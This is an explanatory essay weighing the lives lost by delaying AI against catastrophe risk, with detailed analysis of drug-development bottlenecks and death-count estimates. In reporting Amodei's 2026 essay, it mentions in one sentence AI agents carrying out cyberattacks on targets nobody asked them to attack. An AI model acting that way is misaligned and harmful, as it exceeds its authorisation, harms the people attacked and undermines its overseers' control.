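# The cost of delaying AI if it would bring rapid medical breakthroughs

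## What is the argument that slowing AI costs lives?

The cost of delay is the number of lives, or years of life, lost because a beneficial technology arrives later than it could have. In debates about AI, the phrase mostly concerns medicine. Several leaders of AI companies expect or hope that their systems will cure diseases that kill millions of people a year. If they are right, delaying the systems would also delay the cures. Supporters of fast development cite this cost when arguing against proposals for a pause, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing or deploying the most capable AI.

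Those proposals differ a good deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI because they think superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) would almost certainly kill everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says AI companies should keep training models but improve them more slowly, so that safety work can keep up.

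The objection to all such proposals has four steps:

1. Every day many people die of causes that better medicine could prevent.
2. Advanced AI would bring that medicine much sooner than human researchers could on their own.
3. Slowing AI postpones the medicine.
4. So slowing AI costs lives.

Steps 1 to 3 are empirical, so evidence could in principle show any of them to be false. Step 4 follows from them if "costs" means only that more people die than would have died otherwise. It becomes a moral claim when someone uses it as a reason against a pause, because they must then assume that a death faster AI would have averted matters roughly as much as any other death. Concluding that nobody should slow AI requires a further moral judgment, which weighs the lives lost by waiting against whatever waiting protects.

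Each step has a standard reply. For step 1, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day from disease, aging and other tragedies. The reply is that many of these people die because they cannot afford or reach treatments that already exist. Step 2, the acceleration premise, assumes that advanced AI would fit decades of medical progress into a few years. Amodei's 2024 forecast, quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), was 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Critics answer that experiments and clinical trials set the pace of medicine, and that more intelligence would not make them run much faster. Against step 3, they argue that a government could slow general-purpose models and leave specialized medical AI alone. Defenders respond that a system able to do a researcher's whole job would speed up medicine the most, and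 that a pause would hold back exactly this kind of system. People who grant step 4 usually reply that AI that arrives too early might kill far more people than a delay would.

Bostrom thinks this last reply ignores the deaths that will happen without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom responds that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will die anyway, most of them within decades. For the same reason, he rejects the common comparison between building AI and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the untreated disease adds a small risk every day. A more skilled surgeon might become available later, but the patient could die before then.

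### The concepts behind the argument

An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. If a regulator spends an extra year testing a drug that turns out to work, the patients who die that year but would have lived with the drug are an opportunity cost of the testing. Nobody can identify these patients afterwards, which is why accelerationists talk of an "invisible graveyard". Tristan Harris discusses the phrase on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the AI industry.

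Harris's guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, uses the concept against the AI companies. She puts spending on the race to superintelligence at more than $540 billion in 2026, compared with $7.2 billion a year for the US National Cancer Institute, and argues that cancer patients are already losing out. The comparison is loose, because the institute is only one funder of cancer research and investors who stopped building data centers would not necessarily fund cancer research instead.

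The catastrophe probability, which people in the field often write as p(doom), is the chance that launching advanced AI kills everyone. If it were 5 percent, the expected number of deaths among the about eight billion people alive would be 400 million. This figure is a probability-weighted average, since in this simple picture the launch kills either everyone or no one.

A mortality hazard is the chance of dying per year. If it stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so a person with a hazard of 2.5 percent a year can expect to live another 40 years. Bostrom notes that healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a hazard of about 0.07 percent. Someone who stayed at that hazard by not aging could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Much of the argument's force comes from this number, since a person who dies just before medicine can prevent aging loses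 centuries of life, not just a few years of old age.

Discounting means counting future benefits for less, by a fixed percentage per year. At a rate of 3 percent, a year of healthy life 24 years from now counts for about half as much as one today, and a year of healthy life a century from now counts for about a twentieth. Discounting therefore makes those distant centuries of extra life count for much less, but it barely changes how much the danger of dying soon counts. Bostrom finds that discounting generally favors launching AI later, though it can favor launching earlier if life after a successful launch would be far better than life now, as well as longer.

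Finally, people disagree about whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, the only interests that matter are those of people who exist now or who will exist whatever we choose, so the happiness a child would have is no reason for a couple to have that child. On the impersonal view it is a reason, because good lives count even if they depend on our choice. Human extinction would therefore mean the loss of about eight billion lives on the person-affecting view, but on the impersonal view the loss would also include every good life that later generations would have had.

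### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the argument bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay he posted on the firm's website on October 16, 2023. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that an AI would have prevented, had it been built, "a form of murder".

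Some news outlets changed what Andreessen called murder. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) applied the phrase to a pause on AI development, and a 404 Media headline applied it to AI regulation. In the original, Andreessen calls the deaths murder and blames them on "deceleration", which could include a company choosing to slow down. The essay also had a political audience. Axios reported that Andreessen had influence with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was due at Schumer's forum on AI eight days later.

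Andreessen offers little support for the empirical steps. He writes that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and he lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He doesn't estimate the number of deaths, the date of any cure or the probability of catastrophe. Some of his examples also don't fit the conclusion well. Software that prevents car crashes doesn't have to be superintelligent, so a pause on the most capable systems could exempt it.

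He deals with the danger from AI mostly by dismissing the people who raise it. He lists "existential risk", which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, among the names for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. He also counts the Precautionary Principle as an enemy. This is roughly the rule that the backers of a new technology should show that it is safe before others have to live with it. He argues that the principle would have blocked nearly all progress since people first used fire, and that it did great damage by holding back nuclear power. This is a serious point about past caution, but it is weak evidence about a technology that might kill everyone at once, because nobody would have survived such a mistake to record it.

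"Murder" is the most doubtful part of the argument, because murder normally involves an intention to kill, and people who want a pause do not intend anyone's death. A milder charge is that they let people die, which is how Harris describes the accusation. Andreessen's side can reply that blocking help is different from failing to give it. If a gunman stopped a surgeon from operating and the patient died, most people would say that the gunman had harmed the patient, not merely failed to help. A law that forbids a company to build a life-saving system looks more like the gunman's act than like a failure to give to charity.

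The surgeon example works, though, because the operation endangers nobody except the patient. If it also had some chance of killing everyone in the city, most people would want the surgeon to wait. So whether a pause wrongs the people who die during it depends partly on how dangerous the AI is, and calling the deaths murder doesn't settle that.

### Cost, size of the cost, and risk

Andreessen treats the claim that slower AI would lead to more deaths as enough to show that nobody should slow AI. But there are three separate claims here: that delay does harm, that the harm is large, and that it outweighs the risk of not delaying.

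Delay has a cost if AI would save some lives and a slowdown would postpone some of the saving, which takes very little evidence to show. Even Javorsky, who thinks the promise of a superintelligent cure for cancer doesn't hold up under scrutiny, is enthusiastic about AI that finds breast cancer in mammograms or predicts whether a new drug will be toxic. The cost is large only if the acceleration premise is true or close to true. Showing that the cost outweighs the risk also requires estimating the probability of catastrophe and how far a delay would lower it, and deciding whether future generations count.

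Someone could accept that delaying AI would lead to an enormous number of deaths and still favor waiting. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. If AI would prevent all of them from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 62 million deaths. If the extra year of safety work lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the eight billion people alive today in expectation, more than the delay would lose. A reduction of half a point would save only 40 million, and the delay would lose more lives than it saved. The delay breaks even at a reduction of a little under 0.8 percentage points. Two people could therefore agree on how many deaths a delay would cause and still disagree about a pause, because they disagree about how much it would reduce the risk. This rough calculation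 includes only people alive today, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting.

Amodei wants to slow AI down even though he accepts that delay would do great harm. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that he feels the urgency personally, since his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. In the same essay he calls for slower progress because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about safety, but now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

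Amodei's view of what a delay would achieve has changed, but his hopes for medicine seem about the same. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 video he told prospective investors in Anthropic that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. A video for investors is poor evidence about when cures will come, but it shows that Amodei was still making the forecast after he asked for a slowdown.

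The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, goes further than Amodei and calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it. This claim is about proportion, so it could hold even if overregulation led to many millions of deaths. Grace also thinks a society that stopped AI would probably not keep it off for an extremely long time, which would limit the harm. She compares the worry that it would to a person on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

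Bostrom, by contrast, concludes that if we count only people alive today, the lives lost to delay often outweigh even a high risk of catastrophe. In many of the cases he models, however, he favors developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it in full. His acceptance of high risk depends on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003.

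Some people who want slower AI doubt that the cost of delay is large. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, Emma Pierson, an AI professor, describes carrying a mutation that brings a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. She still hopes for delays, partly because she thinks institutions are not ready for what more powerful systems would do outside medicine. But she also does not expect AI to cure cancer soon, since the data are limited and trials on patients cannot run at the speed of a computer. Someone with the same mutation who expected a cure within five years would face a much harder choice.

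## How fast could AI speed up medicine, and what would still take time?

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years comes from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, the best-known defense of the idea that AI could greatly speed up medicine. The 5 to 10 years begin once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, can direct laboratory equipment, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026, or much later. The lack of a cure for cancer so far is therefore not evidence against the forecast, though recent trials do show how quickly a good idea can become a medicine.

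### Why Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up

Amodei, a former biologist, estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, and that together these drive more than half of its progress. Most are new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent, because he thinks the main shortage is of talented researchers. The same few people tend to make the discoveries, often on small budgets, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes in general. Since most discoveries don't depend on one another, many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

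He doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because cells and animals grow at their own pace, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and expensive equipment takes time to build. He is very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years' worth in 5 to 10. These views are consistent if there is a fixed delay that intelligence can't remove, but almost no limit on how much work can be done during that delay.

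These are informed guesses, and the history behind them is less clear than it looks. A discovery often seems obvious only after somebody has made it, and scientists who make several may have better laboratories as well as better ideas. A bigger problem is the time it takes to turn a discovery into a treatment. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators first approved a medicine based on it, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023. If AI made ten discoveries as good as CRISPR in its first year, and each took 11 years to yield a medicine, none would do so within Amodei's ten years. His forecast can be right only if the steps after discovery speed up too.

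### From an idea to a patient

The Covid vaccines show how fast those steps can go when governments and companies remove nearly every delay they can. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020. Two days later, Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design. Britain authorized the first mRNA vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 2. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved two days out of almost eleven months.

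The idea came quickly because researchers had already spent years studying mRNA and related coronaviruses. More intelligence should save the most time on diseases like Alzheimer's, where nobody is sure of the cause and finding a good idea is the hard part.

AI can speed up laboratory work by choosing better experiments and directing robots that work through the night. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) described an automated laboratory, built with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, that cut the cost of producing proteins by 40 percent. GPT-5 proposed the experiments, learned from the results and decided what to try next. In a separate project with the start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a procedure for cloning DNA, which became 79 times more efficient. Researchers therefore get far more out of each attempt, but each attempt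 isn't 79 times faster, because cells still have to grow.

The next step is animal tests, which show whether a treatment is poisonous and whether it does anything useful in a living body. Better computer models could rule out bad candidates early and perhaps replace some of the tests. But finding out whether a drug causes cancer in rats over two years still takes two years. Moderna saved time by running some animal tests alongside its first human trial instead of before it.

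Human trials are usually the slowest part of developing a drug or vaccine. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for a dose and early signs of benefit, and Phase 3 compares the treatment with a placebo or an existing drug in many more people. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on March 16, 2020, and began Phase 3 on July 27. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 40,000 people in their trial and did the final analysis in November, after 170 of them had caught Covid, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. They got an answer so soon partly because the virus was spreading fast and the vaccine worked so well that a few months of infections were enough to show it.

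Amodei builds on this second reason. He thinks much of the delay in trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, like the average cancer drug, which adds a few months of life and has serious side effects. More effective drugs do need smaller trials. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. AI might also help doctors choose whom to enroll. Shimabukuro (2026), who used ChatGPT to help check Amodei's forecast against the evidence up to June 2026, describes an AI reanalysis of a finished Alzheimer's trial. It identified a group of early-stage patients whose cognitive decline the drug slowed by 46 percent. Results in groups chosen after a trial are often flukes, so a new trial would have to confirm this one.

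If a side effect takes five years to appear, testing a stronger drug or choosing patients better won't reveal it sooner. Even during the Covid emergency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose for at least half of the participants.

Regulators then have to decide. AI can prepare an application and help officials check it, but officials remain responsible for the decision, and the law sets many of the steps. The FDA gave the Pfizer vaccine emergency authorization on December 11, 2020, and full approval in August 2021. Amodei says regulators approved the vaccines in nine months, which fits the time from the first human dose to emergency authorization. He says two months would arguably have been enough. Ordinary reviews take longer than the Covid review did. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster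 hope in Q1* (2026), the FDA had started reviewing Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib by mid-September 2026 and should decide in mid-March 2027.

Manufacturing and delivery can be just as slow. Governments saved months by paying for Covid vaccine production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Yet by the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI could design better production processes and plan deliveries, but people would still have to build factories, run clinics and persuade patients to come. Amodei says that medicines, unlike many other technologies, generally get used once they exist, though this is truer of rich countries than of poor ones.

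### How much time faster discovery would save

Suppose a new treatment takes 12 years: 4 for discovery, 6 for human trials and 2 for everything else. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, those 4 years shrink to 0.4 and the total falls to 8.4 years. Speeding up discovery a thousandfold would save only about five more months, because the other 8 years don't change. Halving the length of the trials would save 3 years.

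The number of treatments in development at once also matters. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs up to October 9, so 50 a year is a fair round number. If AI raised the supply of good candidates tenfold from the day it arrived, approvals would stay at 50 a year until the first of the new candidates got through, and then rise to 500. The table shows how many years' worth of drugs, at today's rate, patients would have after ten years.

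| What speeds up | Time per treatment | Years' worth of new drugs after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 years | 10 |
| Discovery, ten times faster | 8.4 years | 24 |
| Discovery, and trials twice as fast | 5.4 years | 51 |
| Discovery, and one year for all later steps | 1.4 years | 87 |

The last row uses Amodei's guess that a very effective drug could get through in about a year from end to end. On these assumptions, speeding up discovery alone would not reach his range of 50 to 100 years, but also running trials twice as fast would just reach it. The calculation is crude because it treats all drugs as equally valuable and ignores drugs already in trials, which would also get through sooner if trials were faster.

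It also assumes that hospitals, patients and factories can handle ten times as many successful drugs, which is probably its least realistic assumption. AI could help by picking better candidates, since only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials now reaches approval. But getting ten times as many drugs from the same number of trials would require every drug tested to succeed. Making trials smaller is more promising. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's benefit, so drugs with about three times the usual benefit would let researchers run ten times as many trials with roughly the same number of patients.

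Running more attempts in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the results of the last. Amodei expects a new treatment will often need "a few tries". Three tries in a row would take about 25 years at 8.4 years each, but about four years at 1.4 years each. So for diseases that nobody understands well, the length of each trial matters more than how many can run at once.

Even if trials remain slow, delaying AI by a year would delay the first resulting treatments by a year. If each treatment takes 8.4 years to reach patients, few of the people who die during a one-year pause could have been saved. Most of the pause's victims would be people who die eight or nine years after AI would have arrived.

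### Can AI get around slow experiments?

McCarty's essay *Levers for Biological Progress* (Asimov Press, November 2024) replies to Amodei. McCarty shares Amodei's hope for much faster progress in biology this century, but he thinks many of today's bottlenecks are physical, not computational. Cloning a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which nearly every molecular biology experiment requires, takes up to a week. *E. coli* bacteria divide every 20 minutes at best, and human cells divide about once a day.

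Cost also limits how many ideas researchers can test. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it stopped falling around 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, so the DNA alone costs about $300 per design. If an AI proposed a million designs in an afternoon, it would still have to choose the few hundred that researchers could afford to make.

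McCarty also argues that biologists understand cells too poorly to replace experiments with calculation. They often can't predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal. An AI might learn to predict such results, but it would need data that nobody has collected, often because the instruments to collect them don't exist yet. He therefore thinks faster experiments and better measurements have to come first and would lead to powerful biological AI.

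Amodei had partly anticipated this. He asks readers to imagine AI as a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, instructs robots or people to run them, and invents new instruments, rather than as a tool that analyzes whatever data people give it. Such a system could produce the missing data itself. McCarty agrees that AI would probably help to solve these problems faster, so they mainly disagree about how long AI would take to get around the bottlenecks. One of McCarty's examples suggests that it could be slow. The biologist Sam Rodriques spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. To find that cause, a robot would have to notice the oily film in the dish.

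McCarty leaves out animal testing and clinical trials, which take more of the 12 years than the bench work, so his essay probably understates the total delay. He also doubts that technical hurdles will be the hardest ones. When aid programs distributed flood-tolerant rice in South Asia, many farmers couldn't get the seeds because their neighbors refused to trade with members of certain castes.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

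Rentosertib is the furthest along of the drugs that AI clearly helped to find and design. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. AI software from the company Insilico Medicine picked out a protein to target and generated a molecule to block it. This took 18 months and about $2.6 million, according to *A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery* on the anonymous website Rentosertib Tracker. Such work usually takes two and a half to four years.

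After that the drug moved at a fairly ordinary speed. The first human trial began in November 2021, and a small Phase 2 trial ran in China from July 2023 to June 2024. According to company results reported in the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy, patients on the best dose could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while patients on the placebo lost 20.3 milliliters. This is encouraging, but the 71 patients were split among four groups, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

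Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, which it plans to expand to 320 patients. The Phase 2 trial had ended 27 months earlier, so the gap between the two trials was longer than the time it took to discover the drug. If the Phase 3 trial and the regulators' review together take another three to four years, rentosertib will reach patients in 2029 or 2030, about ten years after work on it began. AI seems to have saved one to two and a half years, close to what the worked example would predict.

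OpenAI's protein designs of November 2026 are at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that its general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, which normally requires specialized software. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to stick to five targets, and specialized models filled in the amino acids and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) stuck, including at least one for every target. In another task, rewriting the binding loops of six existing nanobodies (small antibodies) produced 182 new versions, of which 128 (70 percent) worked.

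Specialized tools can do better. The original RFdiffusion paper reported a hit rate of 19 percent, and in July 2025 *Latent-X* (2025) reported rates above 90 percent on every target it tried with one class of small ring-shaped molecules. These figures come from different targets and molecules, so they don't rank the tools fairly, but the ranking hardly matters for the speed of medicine. At a hit rate of 11 percent, a laboratory that tests 50 designs can expect about five that stick, which is enough to start with. Raising the rate to 90 percent would save some bench work but wouldn't shorten the years of animal and human trials. GPT-6's result is new because a general system did much of the specialists' work, as Amodei's argument requires.

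No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that sells AI services to drug makers. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib may become the first, depending on what counts as AI discovery or design. Nimbus and Schrödinger found it largely by simulating the physics of how molecules bind, with some help from machine learning. In Phase 3 trials, more than half of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks (AJMC, 2025). The drug then beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu in a direct comparison (Taylor, 2026). An approval in March would show that computer-aided design can yield a drug that beats its competitors. It would be little evidence about speed, and even less about saving lives, since psoriasis rarely kills.

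AI-designed vaccines are at an earlier stage. Shimabukuro describes a first human trial, reported by the University of Cambridge in June 2026, of a vaccine against a whole family of coronaviruses. The vaccine's active component was designed using computer simulations. It produced immune responses in 39 healthy volunteers, which is far from showing that it prevents disease.

### Faster discovery and fewer deaths

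For these results, researchers measured protein binding, breath volume, antibodies and clear skin, but not deaths. To show that AI lowers mortality, they would need trials that compare deaths with and without it, or death rates that fall faster than they already were. A faster decline would be hard to attribute to AI, because death rates fall for many reasons. Shimabukuro cites American Cancer Society figures showing that the US cancer death rate has fallen 34 percent from its 1991 peak, with about 4.8 million deaths averted. Most of that decline came from less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, before AI had much to do with new drugs.

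Amodei uses the same trend to support his forecast. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, which already puts people on track to eliminate most cancer this century, and he thinks reductions of 95 percent or more are possible. At 2 percent a year, however, the rate would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, and would take about 148 years to fall by 95 percent. The decline since 1991 has averaged a little over 1 percent a year, which would mean a drop of around 70 percent in a century. He could still be right, since a real cure would not follow the past trend, but his forecast would then depend on what AI might discover, and the trend would add little support.

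Shimabukuro concludes that the evidence supports faster research, but not the elimination of most cancer or the prevention of Alzheimer's by 2033. That seems right for AI as it stood in June 2026, but it is a weaker guide to what a much stronger system could do. Because trials take so long, even excellent discoveries from 2026 would barely affect death rates before the 2030s, so flat death rates today are weak evidence against the premise that AI would bring rapid medical breakthroughs.

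### Aging is a separate question

The largest claims about the harm of delaying AI depend on medicine that stops aging, which is a much stronger assumption than cures for particular diseases. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 more years, for example, is for someone who doesn't age. Curing cancer would not stop aging, because an 80-year-old without cancer still has an old heart, brain and immune system.

An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Halving that risk at every age would therefore add roughly eight years of life, and cutting it by 95 percent would add about 35. To raise life expectancy from 80 to 150 this way, medicine would have to cut the risk at every age by a factor of more than 400. Removing diseases one at a time is very unlikely to achieve that. Medicine would have to slow aging itself or repair the damage it does.

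Amodei predicts that AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says this would continue the trend of the twentieth century, when life expectancy almost doubled, from about 40 to 75. He admits that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. This seriously weakens the comparison, because a country that has nearly ended child deaths can't make the same gain again. A 2024 study by Olshansky and colleagues, summarized by Shimabukuro, found that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations has risen more slowly since 1990. They consider radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow aging.

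Amodei also notes that certain drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent and that some turtles live for 200 years, so animal biology does not seem to rule out much longer lives. He suggests that once people live to 150, they might reach "escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year of remaining life for every year that passes. He says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

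Aging is also the hardest case for fast trials. A company would need decades to show that a drug makes 50-year-olds live 20 years longer. Amodei therefore thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that shows how fast someone is aging. AI could search for one in blood samples that researchers stored decades ago from people who have since died. But even if a marker predicts death in untreated people, a drug could improve it without slowing aging, and only long follow-up would show whether that had happened. The rules would also have to change. Shimabukuro notes that the FDA has no general category for treating aging, and that a drug for healthy people to take for decades needs extensive safety testing.

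Amodei concedes in a footnote that medicine could double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timeframe without anyone knowing it yet. Some people would surely still take a promising drug before it was proven to work, at their own risk.

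## How many deaths would a delay cause?

Most published counts start from the number of people who die worldwide each day. Writers on AI often put it at 150,000, and Bostrom puts it at 170,000. Both figures are now too low. Our World in Data gives 63 million deaths for 2025. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026), which reproduces United Nations projections, gives 63.6 million for 2026, or about 174,000 a day. Deaths are rising because the world's population is growing and aging, and the UN projects almost 123 million in 2100.

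These totals include every cause of death, so they are closer to an upper limit than an estimate of how many deaths a year's delay could cause.

### Where the figure of 680 million comes from

In a 2025 online argument with an AI safety researcher, Matthew Barnett estimated that a ten-year pause in AI would kill about 680 million people, or 8.3 percent of everyone alive. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all jobs. He started from 63 million deaths a year, expected the number to reach 74 million by 2035, and multiplied a rough average of 68 million by ten. He pointed out that the total is more than the two world wars, the Mongol conquests and three of China's deadliest wars killed combined.

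He then compared these deaths with the risk the pause might prevent. He supposed that AI had a 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it, which he considered optimistic. About 8.3 percent of people would then die during the pause, while everyone's risk from a catastrophe would fall by only 1 percentage point. Even if a two-year pause halved the risk, more people would die during it, about 1.5 percent, than it would be expected to save.

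The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on very generous assumptions about medicine. AI would have to prevent every death in the world from the day it arrived, including those from car crashes and murders, and the pause would have to set medicine back by the full ten years. Barnett openly assumes that AI-enabled medicine could have saved these people. He also says that comparing deaths from old age with deaths in war makes sense only if AI would greatly extend the human lifespan, so his figure depends on medicine that slows or stops aging.

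Elsewhere Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay would cause the deaths of "nearly a billion people". That averages almost 100 million deaths a year, far more than he assumed in his own calculation.

### A more careful count

A better estimate multiplies four numbers:

extra deaths = years of delay × yearly deaths × share of deaths that AI medicine would prevent × share of the delay that reaches medicine

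Suppose AI arrives five years late, 65 million people die each year, AI medicine would prevent half of those deaths, and each year of AI delay sets that medicine back 0.4 years. The delay then causes 5 × 65 million × 0.5 × 0.4 = 65 million extra deaths. Multiplying only the five years by the annual deaths would give 325 million.

The yearly deaths are close to the UN projections. The other inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, not published estimates, and the answer changes a great deal with them:

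| Five-year pause | Deaths AI medicine would prevent | Delay that reaches medicine | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare count | All | 5 years | 325 million |
| AI medicine prevents half of deaths | Half | 5 years | 163 million |
| Other medical work also continues | Half | 2 years | 65 million |
| Weaker AI medicine, and more work continues | One fifth | 1 year | 13 million |
| AI arrives ten years late, not five | Half | 10 years | 325 million |

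Preventing even half of all deaths would be hard. AI would roughly have to end heart disease, strokes and cancer in poor countries as well as rich ones, since the three cause nearly half of the world's deaths. The count should also exclude deaths that ordinary medicine would have prevented by then. If human researchers would have cured a cancer by 2040 anyway, a pause can't be responsible for later deaths from it. But if AI led to treatments that stopped aging, the share of deaths prevented could be well above half.

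"Preventing" a death here also means only postponing it, since everyone whom medicine saves will later die of something else. The formula counts people who die too early to get a treatment that would have helped them. It counts a man of 85 who would have lived two more years the same as a child who would have lived another 70.

### Why slow trials don't make a pause cheaper

Slow trials postpone the deaths that a pause causes, but they don't reduce the number. Suppose powerful AI would arrive in 2028 and its cures in 2038. A five-year pause would delay the AI until 2033 and the cures until 2043, so the extra deaths would fall between 2038 and 2043. If the cures arrived as soon as the AI did, the extra deaths would fall between 2028 and 2033 instead. Both periods last five years, but the later one would probably have slightly more deaths because yearly deaths are rising.

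The same is true if the cures arrive gradually. If AI medicine would prevent 5 percent of deaths in its first year, 10 percent in its second, and so on up to half of all deaths, a five-year pause would delay each step by five years. At 65 million deaths a year, the pause would cause 163 million extra deaths, the same total as if all the cures had arrived on one day, but spread over a longer period.

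A pause does cause fewer deaths if people can use it to shorten the wait between AI and its cures. Suppose three of the ten years in that wait would go on work that doesn't need the new AI, such as building automated laboratories, collecting patient data and setting up hospitals to run more trials. If people do this work during the pause, the AI that arrives in 2033 leads to cures in 2040 instead of 2043. The five-year delay to AI then delays medicine by only two years, which could explain a share of 0.4.

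This only works if someone does the preparation. Governments and drug companies could have paid for much of it already but haven't, and they may see less reason to prepare for many new drugs once those drugs are further away. Preparation can shorten the queue for trials, but nobody can test a drug before it is invented. A share of 0.4 therefore seems possible but optimistic, unless existing AI, or AI exempt from the pause, makes many of the discoveries in the meantime.

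### Can medical AI advance on its own?

Some people who want to slow AI think medical progress would hardly have to slow. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very different from the language models that worry safety researchers, and it can't write text or plan a cyberattack. If most medical progress will come from tools like AlphaFold, pausing only general-purpose models would cause few deaths.

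Barnett disagrees. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs, because medicine depends on the rest of the economy. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, which needed industries that did not exist yet, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He likewise thinks better medical AI alone would not cure cancer or reverse aging, because people also have to develop, manufacture and deliver the treatments.

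He is probably right that specialized tools can't deliver most of what Amodei hopes for. Insilico's software seems to have saved one to two and a half years in discovering rentosertib, but it didn't shorten the trials. An agent that could also design the trials, write the applications and plan the factories would save time at more stages. But people built the helium industry that MRI relies on without AI, and they could build much of what future medicine needs during a pause.

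Barnett also argues that the benefits of general agents are inseparable from their dangers. Safety researchers fear these agents because they could speed up technology so much, which is also why they would be so useful in medicine. Making them safe by making them weaker would remove the benefit too.

This seems only partly true. An agent that plans cancer experiments has to understand biology, design tests and learn from the results. It doesn't need the ability to break into computers or train its own successor, and a company could keep it off the internet. But an agent capable of inventing new laboratory instruments would probably be good at many things that nobody wanted it to do, and containing it would get harder as it improved. So restricting agents in this way may preserve some of the benefit with less of the danger, but probably not all of the benefit.

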